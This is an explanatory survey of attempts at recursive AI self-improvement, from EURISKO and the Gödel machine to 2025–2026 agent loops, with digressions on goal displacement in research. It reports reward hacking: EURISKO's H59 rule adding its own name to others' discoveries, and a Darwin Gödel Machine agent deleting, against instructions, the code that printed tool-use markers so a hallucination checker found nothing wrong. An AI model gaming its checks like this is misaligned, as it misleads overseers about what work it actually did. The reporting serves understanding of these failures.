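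Lenat also had a large part in the wins. EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited 60% of the wins to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The split is his own estimate, and he did not report testing it with a run that left out his morning reviews. By the standards of today's laboratories, this was AI-assisted research by one person.

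### Where EURISKO stalled

EURISKO's rules had access to the whole program, which allowed them to inflate their own scores. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat's group could not see why until they watched it run. Whenever another rule produced a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Blocking this kind of trick was difficult because the rules could change any safeguard in the program's code. To make the scores meaningful, Lenat's group eventually had to limit EURISKO's ability to modify itself by setting aside a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not change.

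The most ambitious kind of self-modification never worked. Lenat had stored EURISKO's control loop, which chose what to work on and which rules to run, in the same format as everything else so that the program could improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", and blames its poor knowledge of programming and of learning. Smaller changes to its own code sometimes helped, though most were useless or harmful. In one useful case, EURISKO learned to replace a slow equality test with a faster one, which also exposed a bug in the Lisp system it ran on.

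EURISKO ran for about 500 hours in mathematics and produced 200 interesting concepts, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics, or roughly one every 45 hours. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat did not report whether the later heuristics came faster than the earlier ones. That would have been the most useful figure for judging whether the improvements compounded. Without it, the case for EURISKO as a working recursive system rests on a few good examples.

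Haase, who built a successor to EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, theorized that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can use the concepts it produces as material for the next round. He found a failure of this kind in AM's rule for getting from sets to numbers. The rule turned lists of the same length into identical rows of one symbol, which Lenat named "Numbers". But the rule could not operate on its own output, so it could make only one discovery. The name also made the discovery look more complete than it was, because AM had no general concept of a class of lists with the same length.

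Other critics thought that Lenat had not shown clearly enough how AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it to illustrate a wider complaint that impressive-looking programs with obscure techniques gave other researchers little to build on. Lenat and Brown, whose paper appeared directly after theirs in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that AM had owed much of its success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it had succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder, and observed that most AI researchers abandoned their projects after a brief period of attention, whereas Lenat kept going back to explain his.

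Outsiders could do little to settle the matter without the code, which turned up only in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer known as White_Flame described finding both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files.

In the 1983 paper, Lenat still planned to continue, concentrating on the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In 1984 he instead started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules, and he worked on it for the rest of his life. According to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a blog post that collects his papers, he had concluded that a program could not run this kind of search on its own without a critical mass of such knowledge. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* adds that he originally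 meant Cyc to assist EURISKO.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky knew EURISKO well and discussed it in his design papers for a seed AI. The longest of the early ones, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), proposed giving the machine a built-in sense for program code, so that it could perceive the structure of its own source as directly as people see shapes. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described a mind with five layers, from the bottom up: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Both papers described at length what such a mind would need, but neither came with a runnable program.

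The institute did start on Flare, the programming language that Yudkowsky's plan had put first. Programs and data in Flare would both be labelled trees, and a program could attach notes to any part of a tree without disturbing other programs. This addressed much the same difficulty that Lenat had spent six years on, since a machine can make sensible changes to code only if the code is in a suitable form. The institute opened the project to volunteers in 2001 and abandoned it within a few years, before the language was finished.

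By then Yudkowsky was changing his mind. He had at first wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, and assumed that a mind so much smarter than ours would work out for itself what was worth doing. He came to think that it would pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, and that nobody would be able to correct those goals if they were slightly wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was an attempt to design goals that would survive repeated self-modification. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was about which goals to choose, and contained little about how to build the machine. He now thought that a seed AI built without a theory of how to make it safe would be a disaster, and developing that theory turned out to be much more work than he had expected.

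*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) explains why a seed AI once looked like the obvious route. Nate Soares, who ran the institute for several years after 2015, argues that in 2003 nothing in AI worked very well, including deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's systems. It was therefore reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program that would do the hard work of improving itself. Instead, researchers got a great deal of intelligence by training networks on enormous amounts of data, and gained little understanding of it. Soares and Bensinger say this surprised Yudkowsky, and concede that the institute was slow to see how far deep learning might go.

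They also say that the institute talked about self-improvement mainly to answer people who doubted that machines could ever far surpass humans. A reader objected in the comments that this was misleading, because the institute had meant to build a seed AI and had said so on its website around 2006. The reader seems to be right about the early years. The 1999 plan was to build something, and Soares, by his own account, came to the field only in 2013 or 2014. But by 2006 the institute had probably stopped working towards a seed AI, even though it still stated that aim. Its visible output in those years was essays, theory and an annual conference. The old aim also survived in a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, which listed the institute among the organisations pursuing a seed AI until an editor flagged it as out of date.

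The institute, which had set out to build a self-improving machine, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent most of the next decade on the mathematics of safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By 2025 it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that year calling for an international halt to such work.

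### The Gödel machine

In Schmidhuber's design, the Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. EURISKO had instead relied on worth scores and Lenat's morning visits to judge its changes.

It has two parts that run side by side. One does the machine's ordinary work and collects rewards for it. The other looks for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the computer, the machine's own initial code, what its makers know about its environment, and the reward it should expect from any given state. The proof searcher writes a candidate replacement for some or all of the machine's code, and then tries to prove that

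U(switch to the replacement now) > U(keep searching),

where U is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. If it finds a proof, the replacement takes over at once. If it doesn't, the machine carries on unchanged.

The searcher is part of the code, so the machine can replace it too. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a single theorem therefore covers improvements to the machine, improvements to its way of improving, and so on. The right-hand side makes the condition very demanding, because the machine has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, counting everything it might find by continuing. Suppose it can expect a reward of 100 with its present code and 110 with the replacement. Proving that 110 is more than 100 isn't enough, because by waiting it might find a replacement worth 130. Any switch it does make is therefore the best choice available,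 as far as its axioms can show.

Such proofs are hard to find. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Some useful rewrites will therefore never have a proof, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine would have to ignore them. The length of the search is probably a bigger obstacle. In the simplest version, the searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. If the shortest program that produces the right proof is 50 bits long, about six characters of text, and runs in a millionth of a second, the search takes around 2⁵⁰ millionths of a second, or 36 years. At 60 bits it takes more than 36,000 years. The machine could shorten the search by improving its searcher first, but it would have to find the proof of that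 improvement with the original, slow one.

A further difficulty is that nobody can write down axioms that would prove a new training method will make a model better at translating French, so engineers find out by trying it. Proving that one version of a sorting program is faster than another on a known computer is possible, because people can write down everything that matters.

MIRI ran into a related problem in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied machines that act only on what they can prove. If such a machine wanted to build a successor that used the same rules of proof, it would have to approve the successor's future decisions in advance, which would require proving that whatever those rules prove is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The machine could approve a successor with weaker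 rules, but that successor could only approve one with even weaker rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some partial ways around the problem. How much it would affect a Gödel machine depends on details of the axioms, but a design meant to keep rewriting itself can hardly avoid reasoning about its own future proofs.

Bas Steunebrink, a colleague of Schmidhuber's at IDSIA, worked with him on implementing the Gödel machine, which they described in papers in 2011 and 2012. To prove something about its next move, a program needs an exact account of its own state while it is running, including parts that most programming languages keep hidden. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore built a virtual machine, a simulated computer, for programs that could inspect and change themselves in this way, and compared different ways to organise the proof search. They did not report a Gödel machine running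 on it that had found a proof and rewritten itself to its advantage. Schmidhuber's guarantee only rules out changes for the worse, so a machine that never rewrites itself still satisfies it.

In 2016 Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems that would grow by learning from experience, and called the usual concern with proofs a distraction. Zhang and colleagues find that later self-improving systems have also replaced proof with statistical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after the earlier proof-based Gödel machine, accepts changes to its code based on benchmark scores.

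### Three failures and no failure rate

Technical difficulty stopped the Gödel machine and was the main problem for EURISKO. Lenat also changed his mind about the method. He decided that the program needed knowledge it could not discover for itself, and he might have returned to EURISKO if Cyc had supplied that knowledge quickly. Yudkowsky changed his mind more fundamentally, because he came to think that success would be dangerous. The Singularity Institute had technical problems too, but it never got far enough for them to stop it.

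Lack of resources is a fairly weak explanation for how the three projects turned out. EURISKO was mostly the work of one man, the institute planned to start with a team almost as small, and two people did the main implementation work on the Gödel machine. More staff might have finished Flare, but MIRI did not go back to building a seed AI even when it was spending several million dollars a year by the late 2010s. Lenat secured funding for decades of work on Cyc, but used it to give the system common-sense knowledge rather than to pursue self-improvement. A computer a thousand times faster would have extended the Gödel machine's search by only about ten bits, or little more than one character.

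These cases illustrate how a project might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail. Even in a random sample of three attempts at self-improving machines, all three would fail about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 63%. These three were not a random sample. They are well known because Lenat won tournaments, Yudkowsky became famous for other reasons and Schmidhuber's design was mathematically elegant, while projects that failed without leaving a paper are missing. Successes are less likely to be missing. A machine that kept improving itself would have been hard to overlook, so anyone choosing three attempts from before 2010 could have known in advance that all three had failed.

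Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every serious attempt, regardless of outcome. The AGI surveys by Baum and his colleagues come closest, but they did not record self-improvement. Even a complete list would include projects that were hardly independent, since Yudkowsky learned from EURISKO and MIRI worked on a problem much like Schmidhuber's. It would also consist mostly of programs like EURISKO, which ran on Lisp workstations of the early 1980s and contained only the knowledge that Lenat had typed in or that it had derived overnight.

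## Why do research programmes build something other than what they announced?

Lenat's work on a self-improving program led him to spend decades recording common sense, and the Singularity Institute ended up campaigning against the kind of machine it had set out to build. Research often changes direction like this, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it. Sociologists, management scholars and computer scientists have described several ways this happens, some of which would make a project less likely to reach RSI. Others would mainly make it harder for the people involved to see that they had not reached it.

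### When the measure becomes the job

The American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and keep applying them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of residence in the United States by going to Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

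AI researchers can end up pursuing a benchmark score instead of the goal it was meant to measure. A laboratory wants a useful model, but usefulness is hard to measure, so managers set a target on a test that useful models tend to do well on. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta second on the site, but Meta had earned it with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

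Meta may have been showing off, whereas Merton's officials sincerely believed in their rules. Either way, Meta put some of its effort into a model that did well in the vote but that its users could not get.

RSI projects are unusually prone to pursuing a measure instead of their real aim, because outsiders, and probably many insiders, can't observe progress towards that aim directly. Suppose a laboratory wants faster research and sets a target for the share of its code that AI writes. Its staff write 10,000 lines a week and its agents write 90,000, so the share is 90%. If the agents start to write 190,000 lines for the same experiments, the share rises to 95%, and managers may receive a bonus, but research is no faster. A count of tasks that AI leads would be a better measure, though staff could still raise it by dividing easy tasks into smaller ones.

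### OpenAI's goals of 2016

Companies also change course deliberately, because one project works and the others don't. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". This definition let him compare what an organisation had intended with what it did, and he applied it to forty years of decisions at Volkswagen. In 1985 he and James Waters described two extremes. A perfectly deliberate strategy would require precise intentions, shared by nearly everyone in the organisation, and no outside interference. A purely emergent strategy would be a consistent course of action that nobody intended. They thought both would be rare and that most real strategies lie somewhere in between.

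OpenAI (2016) listed four technical goals when the company was six months old. One was a "living metric" of how well an agent could achieve its user's goals across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. The others were a robot to do basic housework, an agent to carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language and ask about anything unclear, and a single agent to solve a wide variety of games.

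OpenAI made some progress on all of them. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and other programs for testing agents, but it never became the company's standard measure of progress. In 2019 its robotics team trained a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, though the hand succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. OpenAI had closed that team by 2021 and later began hiring for robotics again. Its game-playing system beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a team battle game, in 2019, but it couldn't play any other game.

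OpenAI's language work began in 2017, when a few researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its units had learned to track whether a review was favourable, though they had not trained it to do this. OpenAI then tried the same idea on more varied text, using a newer kind of network invented by Google researchers, and called the result GPT. Each larger version could do more than the last, and the company devoted more and more of its money and staff to them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

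OpenAI's 2016 list of goals included a language agent, and today's models do much of what OpenAI described. But a reader of the list could not have guessed that this goal would come to dominate the company, or that predicting text would work so well. OpenAI also warned in the list that "the details may change as we gain additional data". Mintzberg and Waters called this kind of plan an umbrella strategy, in which leaders set the general direction and let the details emerge. OpenAI had predicted that progress on one project would help the rest. This was true of at least one training method, which it published in 2017, used for both the mechanical hand and the *Dota* player, and later used to train language models on people's ratings of their answers.

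A company that pursues whatever works could drift towards RSI or away from it. Suppose a start-up sets out to build agents that improve AI, but they turn out to be mediocre at that and excellent at designing chips. Its investors would probably want it to sell chip designs. The founders might still sincerely describe the company as an RSI laboratory long after most of its staff had switched to serving chip makers.

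### The maze experiment

A project that sticks to its aim and measures its progress honestly can still go wrong if the steps that lead to the goal don't look like progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so that you have to push them further in before you can get out.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle, four that showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network to steer it. An evolutionary program tried out the robots, bred new networks from those of the highest-scoring robots, and gradually let the networks grow more complex. They ran the program with different scoring rules and kept the other settings the same.

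Under the goal-directed rule, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. Under the other rule, which they called novelty search, a robot scored more for finishing somewhere unusual. Its score was

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where the d's are the squared distances from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including some from earlier generations. With k = 3, a robot stuck in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 2 from its neighbours, would score (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. A robot that got round a new bend and finished 10, 11 and 12 away from the others would score about 122. Closeness to the goal had no effect on the score. The program checked each robot only to see whether it had finished within five units of the goal, in which case the run had succeeded.

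In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends led towards the goal, so a robot had to pass through areas further from the goal before it could reach it. Goal-directed search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Lehman and Stanley also ran the program with random scores, and it succeeded in 4 runs, so aiming at the goal was no better than choosing at random. Both methods always solved the easier maze, but goal-directed search needed about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000.

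Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to mislead, and straight-line distance is a crude measure of progress in a maze. Goal-directed search would probably have done well if they had used a floor plan to measure distance along the corridors instead. The fault therefore lay in the measure, and a goal with a better one might have caused no trouble. Lehman and Stanley reply that the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal may be difficult or impossible to work out in advance, so a better measure may not be available. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) extend this to a general hypothesis that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", which a few mazes can illustrate but not establish.

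Another of their experiments suggests caution about novelty search. When they removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that the robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2, which is not a significant difference. With the walls in place, a robot often had to learn to steer to reach anywhere new, but once they were gone it could finish somewhere new just by leaving in a slightly different direction.

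AI research is more like the maze without outer walls, because there are endless new things to try and most of them lead nowhere. The experiments therefore give only weak support to Recursive Superintelligence's strategy of looking for RSI through open-ended search. They give better support to the suspicion that a sensible-looking measure can lead a project into a dead end. In 2000, anyone scoring AI programs by how close they were to a seed AI would have given a low mark to a neural network that read handwritten digits, yet today's models descend from that line of work. A laboratory that now rewards every monthly gain in research speed might end up with agents that run assigned experiments very quickly but have never learned to choose which experiments to run.

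### Naming a program after a hope

Researchers can also miss their target without noticing if they have already given its name to something else. In 1976 the American computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott said the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the passage from a paper by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

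McDermott's examples included the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. The program compared its current position with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. It could solve logic problems and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, once people had specified which operations reduced which differences. McDermott thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. The program would have worked equally well under that name, but nobody would have thought that general problem-solving was nearly finished.

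McDermott also made fun of researchers who write about a second version of a program as though they had built it. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after McDermott's paper, describes McDermott's imaginary researcher, who lists the faults of version I and treats the list as if it were version II. This discourages other people from building version II, because it seems that somebody already has. Paine thought researchers were still doing this 33 years later. The Singularity Institute published long descriptions of a seed AI without having written even a version I.

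McDermott's test, which replaces a program's wishful name with a meaningless one such as G0034, is useful for the phrase "self-improving". Suppose a company announces a self-improving agent. Under the name G0034, the same system might be described as a program that edits the instructions it gives to a language model, runs a coding test, and keeps the edit if the score goes up. With that description, it is obvious to ask whether the language model itself ever changes and whether G0034 gets better at choosing edits. OpenAI's "research intern" is also a wishful name, but it comes with a definition.

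### Japan's Fifth Generation project

All four problems affected Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to some extent. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the project in 1982 and funded it, and a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried it out. According to Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, MITI's advisers had planned it in well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 (reported in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*).

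The Japanese planners presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the conference's programme committee, wrote that the new computers' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". Gaines quotes this in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) and goes through the plan's 27 projects, most of which had numerical targets.

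| Planned system | Target |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | A vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at 30% or less of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules of inference |
| Typewriter controlled by speech | 10,000 words, with errors corrected by analysing the meaning |
| Picture store | About 100,000 images, any of them retrieved within a tenth of a second |
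| Go-playing program | The standard of a first-grade amateur |

Gaines called several of these targets "not very demanding", which now looks optimistic, at least for translation. He also suggested viewing the applications as test cases that would push the underlying technology to its limits.

Furukawa describes a different goal, a prototype computer with about a thousand processors that would run logic programs at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the machine works out what follows from them. Each small step counts as one inference. ICOT was betting that enough of these steps, done in parallel on specially designed hardware, would provide a basis for intelligent machines.

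The Fifth Generation Computer Project cost about 54 billion yen over eleven years, a year longer than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to 417 million dollars and says the project employed around 100 young engineers. MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion in the next three and 3.6 billion in the last. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that the planners decided the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one, so that they could take account of what had worked.

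ICOT did build its machines. The Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) counts five models, the largest with 512 processors, about half the planned number. Furukawa forecast that a later circuit board would perform 20 million inferences per second, which he said was 100 times the speed of ICOT's hardware. That implies about 200,000 per processor and roughly 100 million for the 512-processor machine, at the bottom of the target range. The processors also worked well together. ICOT reports that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one.

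ICOT concluded that the project had "achieved its initial goal". An official quoted by Kahaner said only that it had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, summarised foreign researchers' views in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). Most admired the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Some foreign supporters had also hoped for proof that logic programming was better than the alternatives, and conceded that the applications showed only that it was practical.

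ICOT's summary of its results does not mention a 100,000-word translator or a speech typewriter. Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing*, a paper from the mid-1980s, that the launch had put great emphasis on AI and on making computers easier to use, but that ICOT was concentrating on hardware and did no direct research on either. This is too strong for the project as a whole, because Furukawa lists work on language understanding, theorem proving and legal reasoning. But much of this work served to show what the machines could do. By 1987 ICOT's director, Fuchi, was presenting the project in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* as a source of "basic technologies" for later systems, including translation systems.

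ICOT may have retreated to building the parallel machine, or its engineers may have intended that all along. The 1981 plan included both the applications and the prototype, so ICOT could fail to deliver most of the applications and still truthfully say it had met its goal. In Perrow's terms, the translator and the typewriter were closer to the official goal, and the parallel machine was the operative goal.

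Goal displacement probably explains more of this than the other mechanisms. Gaines thought the project's commercial purpose was to create a mass market for Japan's growing output of chips by making computers that anyone could use. But ICOT mainly measured success in inferences per second, and a machine can make 100 million inferences a second and still translate badly. Much of ICOT's software ran only on its own special computers, so most people elsewhere had no way to run it. When the main project ended, ICOT started a two-year follow-on project to move the software onto ordinary Unix machines.

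Misleading names also did some damage. The planners called their stores of facts and rules "knowledge bases", and Gaines warned that the term could give "a false sense of security about the transition from data to knowledge". He suggested the plainer name "data and rule base". "Inference machine" has the same problem, since "inference" also describes how a detective solves a crime.

ICOT did change course when something failed. It started with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that Prolog had no good way to describe several things happening at once. Its researchers designed a new language to solve this, and Furukawa considered that language the project's most important achievement. But they did not reconsider logic programming itself, which ICOT had chosen before building anything and had made the basis of its hardware, language and applications. OpenAI, by contrast, could drop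 its household robot when the language models took off, partly because it had not designed the rest of the company around the robot.

### Projects that built what they announced

Large projects sometimes deliver what they promised. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, and the crew of Apollo 11 came home in July 1969. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 to make an atomic bomb and tested one in July 1945. Feng-hsiung Hsu started work on a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and moved to IBM in 1989 to build one that could beat the world champion. His team's computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

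These projects changed their methods while keeping the same goal. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from a reactor, because the bomb would start to react too early and blow itself apart. Within weeks they reorganised the laboratory around a harder design, which compressed the plutonium with explosives. The project had also paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, since nobody knew which would work.

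Apollo, the Manhattan Project and Deep Blue all had an end state that anyone could check. The astronauts would either come back or not, and a chess match has a score. All three also had funding that lasted until the work was finished, though NASA's budget was already falling by the time of the landing, and they relied on science that people mostly understood at the start. Newton's laws were enough to plot a course to the Moon, and physicists had discovered fission in 1938. Deep Blue used search methods from the 1950s on much faster hardware. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had played versions of his chess program against each other and found that looking one move further ahead added around 200 rating points, so IBM had good reason to think that a fast enough machine would beat the world champion.

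Three famous successes prove little by themselves, just as three famous failures did not give a failure rate, so it helps to look at projects that lacked one of the conditions. The Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, had a clear end state and well-understood physics, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about 2 billion dollars. The National Ignition Facility in California had the money and a precise aim, which was to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put in. Its managers expected to succeed by 2012, but the plasma did not behave as their models had predicted, and they did not succeed until December 2022. Weak science delayed that project by ten years but did not stop it.

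The Fifth Generation project had steady funding too, so funding alone isn't enough. It also had a checkable target in its prototype, but no good reason to think that the prototype would lead to machines that could translate or understand speech.

Success at a checkable target can also hide failure at a larger aim. Many early AI researchers took up chess hoping to learn how people think. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Deep Blue did what its team wanted but contributed little to the understanding of human thought.

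### How RSI compares

A developer could give fully autonomous RSI a checkable end state by promising to train a successor without any employee choosing an experiment, but no large developer has made that promise yet. Compounding is harder to check because it is a rate, so no single event would show that r had passed 1. The company might need several more model generations to be sure that it had. AI-assisted research is much easier to check, but it makes a poor target because the large developers already do it.

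Anthropic's spending commitments alone are far larger than the roughly 25 billion dollars that Apollo cost, even after allowing for inflation, so the amount of money is not the obstacle. But Apollo's rockets had no other customer, whereas an AI company can rent out the computing power that its research agents use, and may do so after a bad quarter or when a new product becomes popular. AI-assisted research has one financial advantage over Apollo, because an agent that saves researchers time is worth paying for straight away, while a half-finished Moon programme is worth very little. Autonomous research lacks this advantage as long as people choose better experiments than the machine does. During that time, only a company that wanted autonomy for its own sake, or expected it to pay off later, would keep developing it.

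The science is the weakest point for the autonomous form, because nobody can yet measure how well a model chooses research tasks worth doing. The best case for optimism is that models have improved fairly regularly for years as developers added computing power and data, moving from short programming exercises to tasks that take skilled people many hours. A developer could reasonably expect this to continue, as IBM did with the trend in Thompson's chess results. But Thompson measured strength at chess, which was exactly what IBM wanted. Most tests of AI research ability use a task and a standard that people have already chosen, so they provide much less evidence of whether the model would have picked a worthwhile task itself. Until someone can measure that ability and show how it improves with computing power, a date for closing the loop deserves about as much trust as the fusion managers'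 date of 2012.

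## What have experiments in building self-improving systems produced?

Since 2025 several groups have built systems in which AI rewrites AI code, keeps the changes that score well and then tries again. Nearly all of these systems work on tasks that people chose and a computer can score. Many change only the harness, the code that gives the underlying language model its tools, instructions and memory. Some have produced better results than skilled engineers achieved by hand. There is much less evidence that a system also got better at making improvements.

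### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's design required with tests of each change. The experiment began with one coding agent, a simple harness around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

The program ran for 80 rounds. In each round it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted 10 programming tasks, and the most promising agents then attempted up to 200. Any agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

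The program favoured parents with high scores and few offspring, so it could choose an agent with a score of 30% and no offspring more often than one with 40% and six. Every agent in the archive had some chance of being chosen. This mattered because the line that led to the best agent went through two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56, much as the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze sometimes had to move away from the goal to reach it. A version of the program that always built on the latest agent did worse.

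On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a good engineer might make, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a problem and having a model pick the best one. The gains also carried over to a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19% in the starting harness and 59.5% in the evolved one.

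The language model never changed. People wrote the benchmark, the rules of the archive and the procedure each agent followed to look for its next improvement, and the agents could not edit any of these.

In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent cheated its scoring system. Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented test results without running anything, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. To detect the fault, their harness printed markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2 by deleting the code that printed the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checker found nothing wrong. An agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers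 had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and report that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. EURISKO's H59 had exploited its scoring system in much the same way four decades earlier.

### Savings at Google and on a small model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) searches for better programs of many kinds, including some that Google uses to train AI. Engineers mark the part of a program that may change and write a function that scores the result. Gemini models suggest edits, the function scores the edited programs, and the better ones serve as examples for the next suggestions. The models and the scoring function stay fixed.

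AlphaEvolve found a program for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another change made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this gain feeds back into AlphaEvolve, but Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months to reach the next version. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals three or four days of the field's ordinary progress.

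Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics card, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text. Karpathy chose the measure and wrote the agent's instructions. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% saving on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. But the model being trained was far too weak to do the agent's job, so the loop could not have improved the agent itself, however long it ran.

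According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2.7, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, wrote all the code for its own harness (the workspace it operates in) and then upgraded it, for a 30% gain on the company's in-house tests. Outsiders can't easily check that gain. Researchers set the goals and decide on the next steps.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran a loop at a more realistic scale. They entered a public competition in which contestants further trained the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model to solve logic puzzles. In each round, eight identical agents each received a copy of a training set-up that people had written and checked. One left it unchanged as a baseline, and the others each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training method. Another agent then summarised the results,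 and a further one wrote the plan for the next round.

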